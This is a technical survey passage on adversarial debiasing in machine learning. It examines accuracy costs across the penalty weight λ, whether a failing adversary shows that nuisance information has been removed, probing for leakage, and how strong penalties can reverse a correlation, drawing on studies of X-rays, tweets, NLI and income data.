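Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) happened to observe a case like this in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*. In their CheXpert X-rays, 2.39% of male and 2.42% of female patients had pneumonia. A network can predict a patient's sex from such images, but the score from an ordinary pneumonia classifier predicted it no better than chance. Sex did not help to predict pneumonia, so an adversary given that score would have had nothing to remove.

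Conditional independence imposes no such minimum error, even when base rates differ, because a perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* makes the same point about accuracy parity, which requires only that both groups have the same error rate.

Invariance can reduce accuracy even when the floor is zero. An encoder may store disease and sex in the same features and lose both when the adversary acts against one, or training may go badly. In one of the student datasets that Dang and colleagues studied, the share of correct answers was 71.8% for men and 69.4% for women, so the floor was 0.024. They tried λ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 and found no usable setting. Where accuracy fell, the floor was too low to explain the loss.

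Part of the trouble may be that this kind of adversary does not target the gap that concerned Dang and colleagues, which was in how well the models ranked men's and women's answers. It targets the gap between the shares of men's and women's answers predicted to be correct. Before any debiasing, those shares differed by 1.5 to 2.7 percentage points, about the true difference, so enforcing marginal independence could do little to help.

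### Recent measurements

Talukdar and colleagues published a sweep of λ in October 2026. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify social media posts as normal, offensive or hateful, while an adversary predicted which of eight demographic groups a post was about. Another loss, with a fixed weight, trained the model to pick out the words that human annotators had marked as their reasons. Talukdar and colleagues measured fairness by an explanation gap, the difference between the best and worst groups in how well the words behind the model's predictions matched the annotators' words.

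| λ | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Explanation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.6% | 0.732 | 0.052 |
| 0.1 | 76.1% | 0.737 | 0.048 |
| 0.3 | 76.2% | 0.738 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 76.3% | 0.739 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 75.8% | 0.733 | 0.024 |

Accuracy and macro-F1, which weights the three classes equally, both peak at λ = 0.5, and even λ = 1 does slightly better than no adversary. The adversary therefore seems to improve both scores, but I wouldn't put much weight on this. All five accuracies are within 0.7 percentage points of each other, and the standard error of each would be about one point if a tenth of the 20,148 posts served as the test set. An appendix also gives macro-F1 at λ = 0.1 as 0.745, which would make the weakest penalty the best one. The explanation gap falls more steadily, but it does not measure whether the predictions depend on the group.

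*Toward Equitable Recovery*, the flood aid study of December 2025, found a clearer loss of accuracy. As λ rose from 0 to 2, the share of the variation in damage that the model explained fell from 0.811 to 0.761. The gap between the districts with the highest and lowest average predictions fell from $6.54 million to $3.54 million. Raising λ from 0 to 0.5 narrowed the gap by $1.67 million, while raising it from 1 to 2 narrowed it by only $0.28 million, with a larger loss of accuracy.

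These numbers are weak evidence because the test set had only 17 areas across 11 districts. The fairness measure is also questionable here, because even a perfect forecast would differ between districts. One district, Sunamganj, had $159.6 million of the $405.5 million in total damage.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, from May 2026, compares gradient reversal with ordinary training on both correct and incorrect labels, but does not sweep the trade-off weight. In its main experiment, networks marked a region in photographs of faces. The experimenters left the men's masks (the correct regions) intact and shrank half of the women's, to imitate annotators who draw too tightly around one group. They scored predictions by IoU, the area that the predicted and reference regions share, as a percentage of the area they cover together.

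| | IoU, correct masks | Gap between sexes | IoU, biased masks | Gap between sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 | 5.5 | 89.3 | 11.5 |
| Gradient reversal | 92.4 | 6.7 | 89.2 | 11.7 |
| Conditioning on sex | 96.7 | 0.5 | 89.0 | 12.0 |

Gradient reversal lowered the score on the correct masks by 0.7 points and widened the gap between the sexes. On the biased masks it seemed to lower the score hardly at all. The third row is the paper's own method, which gives the network each person's sex during training instead of hiding it, so the network can learn the two annotation styles separately. At test time it treats everyone as a man. This method is the best of the three on correct masks and the worst on biased ones, so someone with only the biased masks would have ranked the methods in almost the reverse order.

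Results on the other datasets were mixed. On cell images, gradient reversal raised IoU from 91.2 to 91.8. On skin lesion images, it lowered IoU from 81.7 to 80.3 but narrowed the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 to 13.9. However, no single correct mask exists for the skin lesion images.

In an older experiment, only the training data had equal base rates. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020 but not posted publicly until 2025, Iftimie and Zinn classified tweets as normal, spam, abusive or hateful. The nuisance label was each tweet's dialect, which another classifier had predicted to be African-American or White-aligned English. They tried several values of λ up to 2.

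When the dialects had different mixes of labels in the training set, gradient reversal changed accuracy from 80.1% to 80.8%, and the disparities stayed about the same. An appendix lists the accuracy without gradient reversal as 81.4% instead of 80.1%, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose or fell. When both dialects had the same mix of labels in the training set, gradient reversal lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 74.9%. The whole loss came from White-aligned tweets, where accuracy fell from 77.2% to 73.6%.

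The floor for that second training set was zero, but the test tweets kept their original mix, in which the dialects differ. Iftimie and Zinn's model lost 2.8 points but moved closer to equalized odds on normal tweets, as the gap between dialects in how often it recognised them as normal shrank from 0.199 to 0.150 or less. It also moved further from demographic parity, as the gap in how often it labelled tweets abusive grew from 0.073 to at least 0.100.

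### Strong weights and collapse

None of these sweeps goes beyond λ = 2. Zhao and Gordon tested λ up to 50 on the Adult data, with an adversary that took the last hidden layer as input. The floor in this table's last column is the base-rate difference of 0.197 minus the measured parity gap. The bottom row gives the values for a model that predicts a low income for everyone.

| λ | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Parity gap | Floor for the sum |
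|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |
| Constant prediction | 24.6% | 0.423 | 0 | 0.197 |

The ordinary network's error rates summed to 0.275, well above the minimum of 0.197 that exact parity requires, so that minimum doesn't force the network to lose any accuracy. By λ = 5, the parity gap had fallen by five sixths, while the overall error had risen by only 0.9 percentage points. The next tenfold increase in λ added 3.5 points of error and reduced the gap by 0.4 points.

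By then the model's overall error was about halfway to that of the constant prediction. The sum of the two error rates and their difference of 0.112 imply an error rate of about 12.4% for women, which is already worse than the 11.3% from predicting a low income for every woman.

Zhao and Gordon also argue that invariant representations should bring the two groups' error rates closer together if the best decision rules for the groups are similar. The difference in error rates fell from 0.115 without an adversary to 0.106 at λ = 5, but rose again to 0.112 at λ = 50.

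Raff and Sylvester used λ = 100 in 2018, and on the Adult data their classifier reported these results:

- **Accuracy:** 0.7543.
- **Discrimination:** 0.0000. This is the difference between the two groups' average predictions.
- **Consistency:** 1.0000. This is 1 minus the average difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction for the most similar people in the data.

A model that predicts the larger class for everyone has a discrimination of exactly 0, a consistency of exactly 1, and an accuracy equal to that class's share of the data. With Zhao and Gordon's base rates, the share of high earners is 0.673 × 0.310 + 0.327 × 0.113 = 0.246, so predicting a low income for everyone is correct for 0.754 of the people. Raff and Sylvester's discrimination, consistency and accuracy all match these values.

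The model probably collapsed, giving nearly everyone the same prediction. This is an inference, since Raff and Sylvester do not report how many people their model placed in the high-income class. The consistency score is strong evidence of collapse, though not proof, because any decision boundary running through a dense group of similar people would lower it. In the same table, an older method has a discrimination of 0.0000 and a consistency of 1.0000 on health data, with an accuracy of 0.7365, while other methods reach about 0.849. On a yes-or-no task, a constant prediction should score that far below the other methods only if they have learned something useful.

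Raff and Sylvester trained for 50 epochs and kept the one with the smallest gap between groups, using accuracy only to break ties. This rule makes a collapsed model a more likely result. A model that gives everyone the same prediction has no gap, so a single collapsed epoch could be chosen over 49 useful ones.

They also note that debiasing raised accuracy on these data by 5 percentage points, and suggest that the protected attribute may allow overfitting. But the comparison network's accuracy was 0.7022, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone. The same selection rule may have chosen a poor epoch for that network. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary network reached 0.843.

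Collapse would also explain why any λ from 50 to 2,000 worked equally well, because once a model predicts the same class for everyone, a stronger penalty has no further effect. Adam's rescaling of the gradients, described in the previous section, would also flatten the curve, and both explanations could hold. In Raff and Sylvester's plot, the Adult results settle only from about λ = 10, so λ did matter below that. A flat curve is reassuring only if the model still does better than always predicting the majority class.

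Some of the other models did not collapse. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 people, discrimination fell from 0.3863 to 0.0006 and accuracy fell from 0.750 to 0.675. Consistency was 0.97. On diabetes data, protecting race and gender together lowered accuracy from 0.629 to 0.598.

In the diabetes data, protecting one attribute also increased discrimination by another, which accuracy doesn't measure. When Raff and Sylvester protected only race, discrimination by gender rose from 0.046 to 0.071, and when they protected only gender, discrimination by race rose from 0.042 to 0.079. They suggest that a model deprived of one source of information substitutes others for it.

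### Invariance can raise accuracy on other data

So far the cost has mostly been a loss on test data that resemble the training data. On other data, the same change to the model can be a gain. Suppose one classifier looks only at sex and calls every man sick and every woman healthy. If a share q of the test patients fit this pattern, its accuracy is q. A second classifier looks only at the lungs and is right for 85% of the patients in every group. The cost of switching from the first to the second is

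$$q-0.85.$$

The switch lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on a matched test set with q = 0.95. It raises accuracy by 35 points on an uncorrelated set with q = 0.5 and by 80 on a reversed set with q = 0.05. Real networks use both kinds of evidence, so their accuracy changes less. With Müller and colleagues' adversary, accuracy also fell slightly on the matched set and rose on the other two.

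Those test sets were artificial, but Janizek and colleagues tested the idea at a real second hospital. Their nuisance label was the view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. Hospitals use portable scanners, which produce front-to-back images, for patients who are too ill to move, so this view usually goes with more disease. In the CheXpert training images, however, pneumonia was less common in the front-to-back images (2.1%) than in the back-to-front images (3.9%). A classifier that learned this link could make errors at other hospitals.

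They trained on CheXpert, from Stanford, and tested on held-out CheXpert patients and on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system. The adversary predicted the view from the pneumonia score alone. Instead of using a reversal layer, they alternated between training the adversary and training the classifier, with λ set to 1. They also tried three simpler remedies. The table gives average AUROC over three runs.

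| | Same hospital system | Other hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversary | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| Deleting images to equalise base rates | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Resampling images to equalise base rates | 0.685 | 0.648 |

The adversary lowered performance by 4.4 points at the original hospital system and raised it by 3.6 points at the other one. The gain is large compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.016 for ordinary training and 0.001 with the adversary. The loss is less certain because the CheXpert test set had only 100 images with pneumonia.

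Breaking the link between view and disease was not enough by itself to produce the gain. Deleting images also broke the link, but removed 35% of the data, and the resulting model did worse at both sites than one trained ordinarily.

Where the classifier will be used determines which of the two figures counts as the accuracy lost to invariance. The adversary would probably lower accuracy again at another hospital with the same unusual link between view and pneumonia as CheXpert. A reported loss means little unless we also know how b and y were related in the test data and, as the face masks showed, who drew the labels.

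## Does a failing adversary show that the nuisance information is gone?

A failing adversary is weak evidence that z no longer contains b. The limits in the previous section depend on the best possible adversary, but a training run has only one network of limited size, trained on the output of an encoder that keeps changing. If this network does no better than chance, z may be free of b. But z may also contain b in a form the network can't decode, or the network may be lagging behind the encoder.

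Suppose z consists of two numbers, each either +1 or −1, that are equal for every woman and different for every man, with all four combinations equally common. The product of the two numbers is then +1 for women and −1 for men, so z fully determines sex. But a linear adversary, which can only add up weighted inputs, can't get its loss below ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the same minimum it would have if the encoder had removed all information about sex. It reaches that minimum with both weights at zero, so the gradient it sends back to the encoder is also zero, and no value of λ would make the encoder remove the information.

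An adversary that lags behind the encoder can miss even a simple group difference. In the circling example from the section on gradient reversal, the group difference at step 4 was −0.44, but the adversary's coefficient was still +1.50. The adversary would have misclassified most people of both sexes, so reversing its answers would have given a good classifier. As the circling continues, its accuracy is above chance at some steps and below chance at others, so the average can be close to 50% even if z reveals sex at nearly every step.

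### Testing with a fresh classifier

A better test is to freeze the encoder after training and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict b from z. Because the encoder no longer changes, the probe can train until it converges.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, applied this test to tweets. They trained a recurrent encoder to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user. An adversary behind a gradient reversal layer, with λ = 1, predicted the author's race, gender or age. The race labels were proxies that an earlier project had inferred from dialect and location. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that the task label gave no information about the author and random guessing would be right half the time. The probe had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same tweets.

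| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversary | Adversary during training | Probe after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 53.9% | 63.1% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 50.5% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 50.4% | 57.3% |

(The adversary's accuracies follow from the published gaps between probe and adversary. For sentiment and race, the text gives 49.0%, which is as informative as 51.0% because one can reverse the answers.)

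Adversarial training removed some information in every case. The probe's margin above 50% accuracy shrank by 59% for sentiment and race, but by only 16% for gender. The near-chance losses that Dang and colleagues reported for student data are therefore compatible with a good deal of leakage.

Elazar and Goldberg checked whether the encoder had removed the information only from the tweets it trained on. They trained probes on 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and the probes still reached 58.1% to 64.3%. On 166,000 tweets not used in adversarial training, the probe for sentiment and race reached 59.7%, higher than on the original development set.

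A larger λ did not reliably reduce leakage. For sentiment and race, the probe's accuracy rose from 56.0% at λ = 1 to 60.2% at λ = 3, and at λ = 5 the network never learned the task. For gender, the probe's accuracy fell to 54.9% at λ = 1.5 but rose back to 56.4% at λ = 3. Larger adversaries, with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, lowered leakage for gender but not for race.

### A random encoder leaks too

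Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) ran the same test on a bias-only adversary in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. But in SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, a model that sees only the hypothesis is right about 69% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. This is possible because certain words predict the label. For example, hypotheses that contain "nobody" are usually contradictions.

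Belinkov and colleagues added an adversary that predicted the label from the encoded hypothesis. They tried six values from 0.05 to 1 for both the weight on its loss (w) and the factor in the reversal layer (ρ). The configuration that did best on validation data lowered test accuracy only from 84.2% to 83.6%, and the adversary did badly during training, as intended. They then froze the hypothesis encoder and trained a new classifier on it. This classifier was nearly as accurate as the full hypothesis-only model, so the encoder still contained most of the bias.

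They also trained a classifier on an encoder with random, frozen weights. It reached 63.26% accuracy, far above the 34.28% from always predicting the most common label. This is probably because the encoder's inputs were pretrained word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, and enough information about the words survives a random network. The embeddings also stayed fixed during adversarial training, so the adversary could not change them. A random encoder is therefore a useful second baseline for a probe, because accuracy well above chance shows that z contains the information but does not show that training put it there.

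Belinkov and colleagues' other method replaced the premise with a random one in some training pairs and reversed the gradient into the hypothesis encoder for those pairs. Strong settings pushed the probe's accuracy below that of the random encoder, but they also reduced accuracy on the main task much more than the first method did. Even the configuration that did best on validation data reached only 78.3% on the test set.

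To see whether the predictions had changed, they looked at the ten words most typical of contradictions. For each word, the table gives the share of hypotheses containing it that the dataset labels as contradictions, how often the ordinary network predicts contradiction for those hypotheses, and the relative change in that rate under three settings, all with ρ = 1.

| Word | Labelled as contradiction | Ordinary network | Adversary, w = 1 | 40% of premises swapped | All premises swapped |
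|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | 0.88 | 0.24 | −16% | −53% | +81% |
| driving | 0.81 | 0.32 | +8% | −50% | +67% |
| Nobody | 1.00 | 0.42 | −14% | −43% | −14% |
| alone | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0% | −83% | 0% |
| cat | 0.84 | 0.31 | −7% | −57% | +86% |
| asleep | 0.91 | 0.39 | +19% | −50% | −13% |
| no | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0% | −53% | +53% |
| empty | 0.93 | 0.30 | +17% | −83% | +17% |
| eats | 0.83 | 0.30 | −38% | −88% | +25% |
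| naked | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0% | −83% | +33% |

The adversary made little difference. The rate fell for four words, rose for three and stayed the same for three, an average change of −3%. Swapping 40% of the premises lowered the rate for every word, for some so far that the network hardly ever predicted contradiction, which is closer to the opposite bias than to neutrality. Swapping all the premises raised the rate for seven words, but the network then never trains on a genuine pair, so the increases are little evidence about debiasing.

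The ordinary network's rates are also puzzlingly low. All 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" are contradictions, and a network with 84% accuracy should recognise far more than 42% of them. Belinkov and colleagues take the low rates as a sign that these words affect the network only slightly. Each word also occurs only 20 to 108 times, so a few predictions could account for some of the changes.

### Does the leakage carry over to new data?

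In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019) questioned what the probes in the Twitter experiments had learned. The age and gender data came from only 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. If the same person's tweets are in both the training and test data, a probe can do well by recognising individuals or their favourite topics without learning anything general about gender.

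Barrett and colleagues therefore tested the probes on users who were not in the training data. After adversarial training, accuracy was 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender, both significantly above chance but lower than in the original study. On other collections, accuracy mostly fell to around 50%, although it was 55.1% for age in blogs. For gender, it was 52.6% on tweets by 100 new authors, 50.7% on another Twitter collection and 49.3% on hotel reviews. They concluded that the original probes had relied on patterns specific to one sample, which would not bias the model's decisions elsewhere.

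The criticism of the data split is sound, and it lowers the credible estimate of leakage for age and gender. The conclusion about new data is less secure. A probe may fail on hotel reviews because it learned cues that do not work there, even if z still contains cues that would. Ruling this out would require training a new probe on encoded hotel reviews. Probes on the network trained without an adversary also failed to transfer in most cases, so the result does not show that adversarial training succeeded.

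Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, for which the original study had found the highest leakage. They describe their results as orthogonal to that study's main claim that adversarial training can't always remove bias.

### Several adversaries

If one adversary misses information, several with different starting weights may miss less. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on a sentiment classifier, using a probe to predict race. Replacing one adversary with five lowered the probe's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but using two raised it to 57.4%. With ten, the network could not learn the main task. When they skewed the training data so that race and sentiment were correlated, five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy from 60.6% to 58.6%.

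Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, had more success on SNLI. They trained up to 20 linear adversaries at once and averaged their losses. They then froze the encoder, trained 20 linear probes and reported the highest accuracy among them, which makes the test stricter.

| Adversaries | z of 256 numbers | z of 512 | z of 1,024 | z of 2,048 |
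|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 66% | 66% |
| 1 | 44% | 52% | 58% | 62% |
| 5 | 42% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| 10 | 43% | 44% | 52% | 57% |
| 20 | 44% | 44% | 52% | 53% |

The nuisance information was harder to remove from a larger z and took more adversaries, presumably because a larger z has more directions in which to store it. This helps explain Belinkov and colleagues' result, which came from one adversary and a z of 2,048 numbers. With ten runs per condition, going from one adversary to five gave a statistically significant improvement for every size except 256. But even the lowest accuracy, 42%, is well above the 34% from always guessing the most common label.

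The ensemble also worked over a wider range of weights. Stacey and colleagues multiply the task loss by 1 − λ and the average adversary loss by λ, so a λ of 0.9 weights the adversary nine times as heavily as the task. A single adversary reduced the bias only once λ reached about 0.9, where task accuracy fell sharply. With 20 adversaries, task accuracy did not fall even at 0.999, the largest λ they tried.

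These gains depend on the kind of probe. For a z of 2,048 numbers and ten adversaries, Stacey and colleagues report:

| Adversaries | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 56% | 66% |
| Non-linear | 61% | 62% |

After training against linear adversaries, a non-linear probe still recovered 66%, as much as a linear probe recovered with no adversary. The example with two numbers and their product shows the same situation. Non-linear adversaries lowered the non-linear probe's figure to 62%, but a linear probe then recovered more than it did after training against linear adversaries. Stacey and colleagues suggest choosing the probe to match the classifier that will use z. For example, a linear task head can't use bias that a linear probe can't recover.

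*FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for linear task heads. The method penalises the statistical dependence between b and the part of z that the head receives, instead of using an adversary. The difference between the groups' average outputs is at most a constant times $\sqrt{d\,H}$, where d is the number of dimensions the head receives and H measures their linear dependence on b. If H is zero, the groups have the same average z, so a linear head gives them the same average output, even if a non-linear probe could still tell them apart.

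### When a probe finds too much

A probe can also indicate leakage where there is none. In the skewed X-ray data, for example, a probe could predict the patient's sex better than chance even if z contained only the diagnosis. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) demonstrated this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* with networks that did not use the nuisance label. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when b and y were unrelated in its data, and it rose as their correlation grew, although z had no features that came from b itself.

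The practical remedy is to train and test the probe on data in which b and y are unrelated. Elazar and Goldberg did this when they skewed the training data, because the probe could otherwise have guessed race from sentiment.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a related problem affects the adversary. For example, an encoder might have to combine two features, m and s, into one number. The feature m is positive for sick patients, and s is positive for men. Among patients who are hard to diagnose, the sick are men and the healthy are women, while the reverse is true among the easy cases.

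| Patient | m | s | Clean encoder: m | Mixed encoder: 0.8m + 0.6s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick man, hard case | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Sick woman, easy case | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Healthy woman, hard case | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| Healthy man, easy case | −3 | 1 | −3 | −1.8 |

An adversary that guesses sex from the sign of this number makes the same guesses with both encoders, so its accuracy is the same for both. But the smallest distance from the task head's boundary at zero grows from 1 with the clean encoder to 1.4 with the encoder that uses sex, so a task loss that rewards a larger margin favours the encoder that uses sex. Kumar and colleagues show that, under some further conditions, the whole adversarial objective favours that encoder too, so training moves away from the clean encoder even when it starts there.

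The proof assumes that the features are already separated, that training changes only linear layers on top of them, and that both classifiers maximise their margins. Real networks rarely meet all three assumptions, so the proof shows that the failure is possible without showing that it is likely.

### Can adversarial training make a clean classifier worse?

Kumar and colleagues tested this on networks without those restrictions. Their measure, the spuriousness score, compares a classifier's accuracy with that of a clean classifier, using only the cases that break the usual link between b and y. If the clean classifier is right 80% of the time and the tested one 60%, the score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. The formula takes the absolute value, so the score can't show whether a classifier follows the original correlation or its opposite.

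On a language inference dataset where negation words were correlated with contradictions, adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two Twitter datasets, it did not significantly reduce the score. Kumar and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2, and none brought the score to zero.

The most worrying results come from artificial sentences. Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers to detect number words such as "fifteen" and made the sentences containing them longer, so length was the nuisance. Ordinary training produced classifiers with a score of zero. Adversarial training did too when the labels were correct, but after the researchers flipped 10% or 30% of the labels, it produced classifiers that used length.

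In a further experiment, they first trained a clean classifier for 20 epochs on sentences whose length was unrelated to the label, until its score was near zero. The score rose when they then began adversarial training. Changing a sentence's length directly also altered the classifier's predictions more than before, especially if length and label were strongly correlated in the adversarial phase. The same procedure raised the score on the language inference data.

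The two results are not equally convincing, because the adversarial phase changed the training method and also added data with the correlation to the clean data. On the artificial sentences, ordinary training did not pick up length even when the correlation was present, so the adversary is a plausible cause. On the language inference data, ordinary training did learn to rely on negation words, so the new data alone might have raised the score. A control that continued ordinary training on the correlated data would separate the two explanations.

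### Present in z, or used by the task head?

Leaked information affects predictions only if the task head uses it. Kumar and colleagues make this objection to Elazar and Goldberg, who counted any recoverable information as a failure.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) measured both in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*. They trained networks to classify tweets as happy or sad, on data in which 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. In the test data, dialect and sentiment were unrelated. Linear probes predicted the dialect from z and, separately, from the network's output. The table also gives the gap between dialects in the true positive rate, which equalized odds requires to be zero.

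| | Task accuracy | True positive gap | Probe on z | Probe on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| Null-space projection | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Several adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Several diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

One adversary hardly changed how well the probe could predict the dialect from z, but it cut the gap by more than half. Null-space projection repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict the dialect and removes the direction in z that the classifier uses. This method removed far more dialect information from z but left a gap almost twice as large as the adversary's. Ranking the two methods only by the probe on z would have wrongly put null-space projection first.

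The diverse adversaries are Han and colleagues' own method. Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights tend to learn the same thing, so the method adds a penalty that pushes their internal representations to be orthogonal and so capture different aspects of z. This lowered the gap from 12.0 to 8.4 and roughly halved its variation between runs, but it did not remove any more of the nuisance information from z.

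This is partly because z came from a large, frozen pretrained encoder with only two trainable layers on top. The adversaries' learning rate was also a tenth of the main model's, so they may have learned too slowly to find what the probe later found. The dialect could still be predicted from the output 61% of the time, rather than the ideal 50%, so the network still used some of the information.

The relevant tests depend on what an organisation releases. If it releases only predictions, the relevant tests are the probe on the output and the gaps between groups. If it passes z to others, as Edwards and Storkey imagined, anyone who receives z can train a new head that uses information the old head did not use.

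## Why can a strong weight make a model learn the opposite correlation?

A strong adversarial weight can also make a model depend on b in the wrong direction. Demographic parity sometimes requires this, a slow adversary can cause it by accident, a bias-only adversary can reward it, and a model that doesn't receive b can produce it through proxies such as hair length.

### Cancelling the nuisance label

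An invented example is small enough to solve by hand. The true signal s and the nuisance label b both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The task is to predict y = s. The model receives $x_1=s+e$, where e is independent noise with a variance of 1, and $x_2=b$. Its prediction is $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and training minimises

$$E\left[(y-f)^2\right]+\mu\,\mathrm{cov}(f,b)^2.$$

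Here μ is the strength of the penalty, not the learning rate. The squared covariance replaces the adversary, because a linear adversary can predict b from f only if their covariance isn't zero. *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias* (Adeli, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar measure, the squared correlation, as the adversary's objective.

Any use of $x_1$ brings in some of b, because s and b are correlated. To see how much, write $x_1=0.8b+r$. The remainder r is uncorrelated with b, has a variance of 1.36 and has a covariance of 0.36 with s. The prediction is then $f=w_1r+cb$, where $c=w_2+0.8w_1$ is exactly the covariance of f and b. The objective becomes

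$$1-0.72\,w_1+1.36\,w_1^2-1.6\,c+(1+\mu)\,c^2.$$

No term contains both $w_1$ and c, so we can minimise over each separately. This gives $w_1=0.36/1.36=0.265$ for every μ, and $c=0.8/(1+\mu)$. The weight on b is therefore

$$w_2=\frac{0.8}{1+\mu}-0.212.$$

It starts at +0.588, reaches zero at μ ≈ 2.78 and approaches −0.212 as μ grows. The table gives the mean squared error on test sets where the correlation between s and b is 0.8, 0 or −0.8.

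| | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on b | Matched | Uncorrelated | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 0 | 0.265 | +0.588 | 0.265 | 0.957 | 1.649 |
| μ = 2.78 | 0.265 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| μ → ∞ | 0.265 | −0.212 | 0.905 | 0.656 | 0.406 |
| Best model without b | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The negative weight cancels the part of b that enters through $x_1$, as the weight of −0.6 did in Zhang and colleagues' toy example. On the training distribution, a stronger penalty brings the covariance of f and b closer to zero but never past it. If all the variables are normally distributed, zero covariance also means that f and b are independent. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) defines demographic parity for numerical predictions as this independence.

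The inversion appears when the model is applied to data in which s and b are unrelated. There, $x_1$ is no longer correlated with b, so the negative weight has no correlation to cancel and the prediction has a correlation of −0.49 with b.

The same happens with the chest X-rays from the first section. The most accurate classifier with demographic parity flagged half of each sex, including 47% of the healthy women and none of the healthy men. If a hospital used it on a population in which half of each sex was sick, and its error rates among the sick and the healthy stayed the same, it would flag 74% of the women and 26% of the men.

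Measuring leakage would not show where to stop raising the penalty. At μ = 2.78 the model ignores b, but its prediction still has a correlation of 0.57 with b in the training data, because s is correlated with b. Someone who raised the penalty until this correlation disappeared would go past 2.78, and the model would learn the opposite correlation. Even at μ = 2.78, the model has a higher error than one trained on $x_1$ alone, because the penalty leaves the weight on $x_1$ at 0.265 instead of 0.5.

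A reversed test set would be an even worse guide, because choosing μ on it would select the strongest penalty available. Every increase in μ lowers the reversed error, and the overcorrected model ends up with an error of 0.406, below the 0.5 of the best model without b.

VQA-CP, a well-known benchmark for answering questions about pictures, has this weakness. It redistributes the examples of an older dataset so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that the two distributions are roughly inverses of each other. They drew answers at random, without using the pictures, and got 25.9% yes/no accuracy on the test set when the probabilities matched the training frequencies. Accuracy rose to 83.3% when the probabilities were proportional to the inverse of those frequencies,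 which was higher than any published method in their comparison.

### When is cancelling a mistake?

The model can cancel b even when optimisation succeeds, because the formula for $w_2$ describes the exact minimum. Similar results hold for yes-or-no decisions. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) shows that when the objective includes a demographic parity term, the best classifier raises the threshold for a positive decision if the input makes the sensitive attribute likely enough. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) also finds that the best fair classifiers adjust the threshold case by case.

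The rule is simpler if the classifier may use group membership directly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that the most accurate rule with demographic parity ranks people by their probability of being positive and applies a different threshold to each group. This rule would suit an employer who wants to hire men and women at equal rates despite different average experience.

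Cancelling b is a mistake when the correlation exists only in the training data. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021) model this situation in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*. In their model, a signal determines the label, and only the way the training images were collected links that signal to b. Their example is a system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning from a car's camera. Photographs of safe roads can come from anywhere, but driving on a flooded road is dangerous, so photographs of flooded roads come from a special facility. The background is then b. A model that cancelled b would treat the facility's scenery as evidence against standing water, and would probably do the same with similar scenery on public roads.

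Reimers and colleagues prove that, for linear relationships, the optimal classifier in this setting violates marginal independence but satisfies conditional independence, like the perfect X-ray classifier in the first section. In the example above, the perfect prediction f = s has a covariance of 0.8 with b, and the penalty counts all of it as bias.

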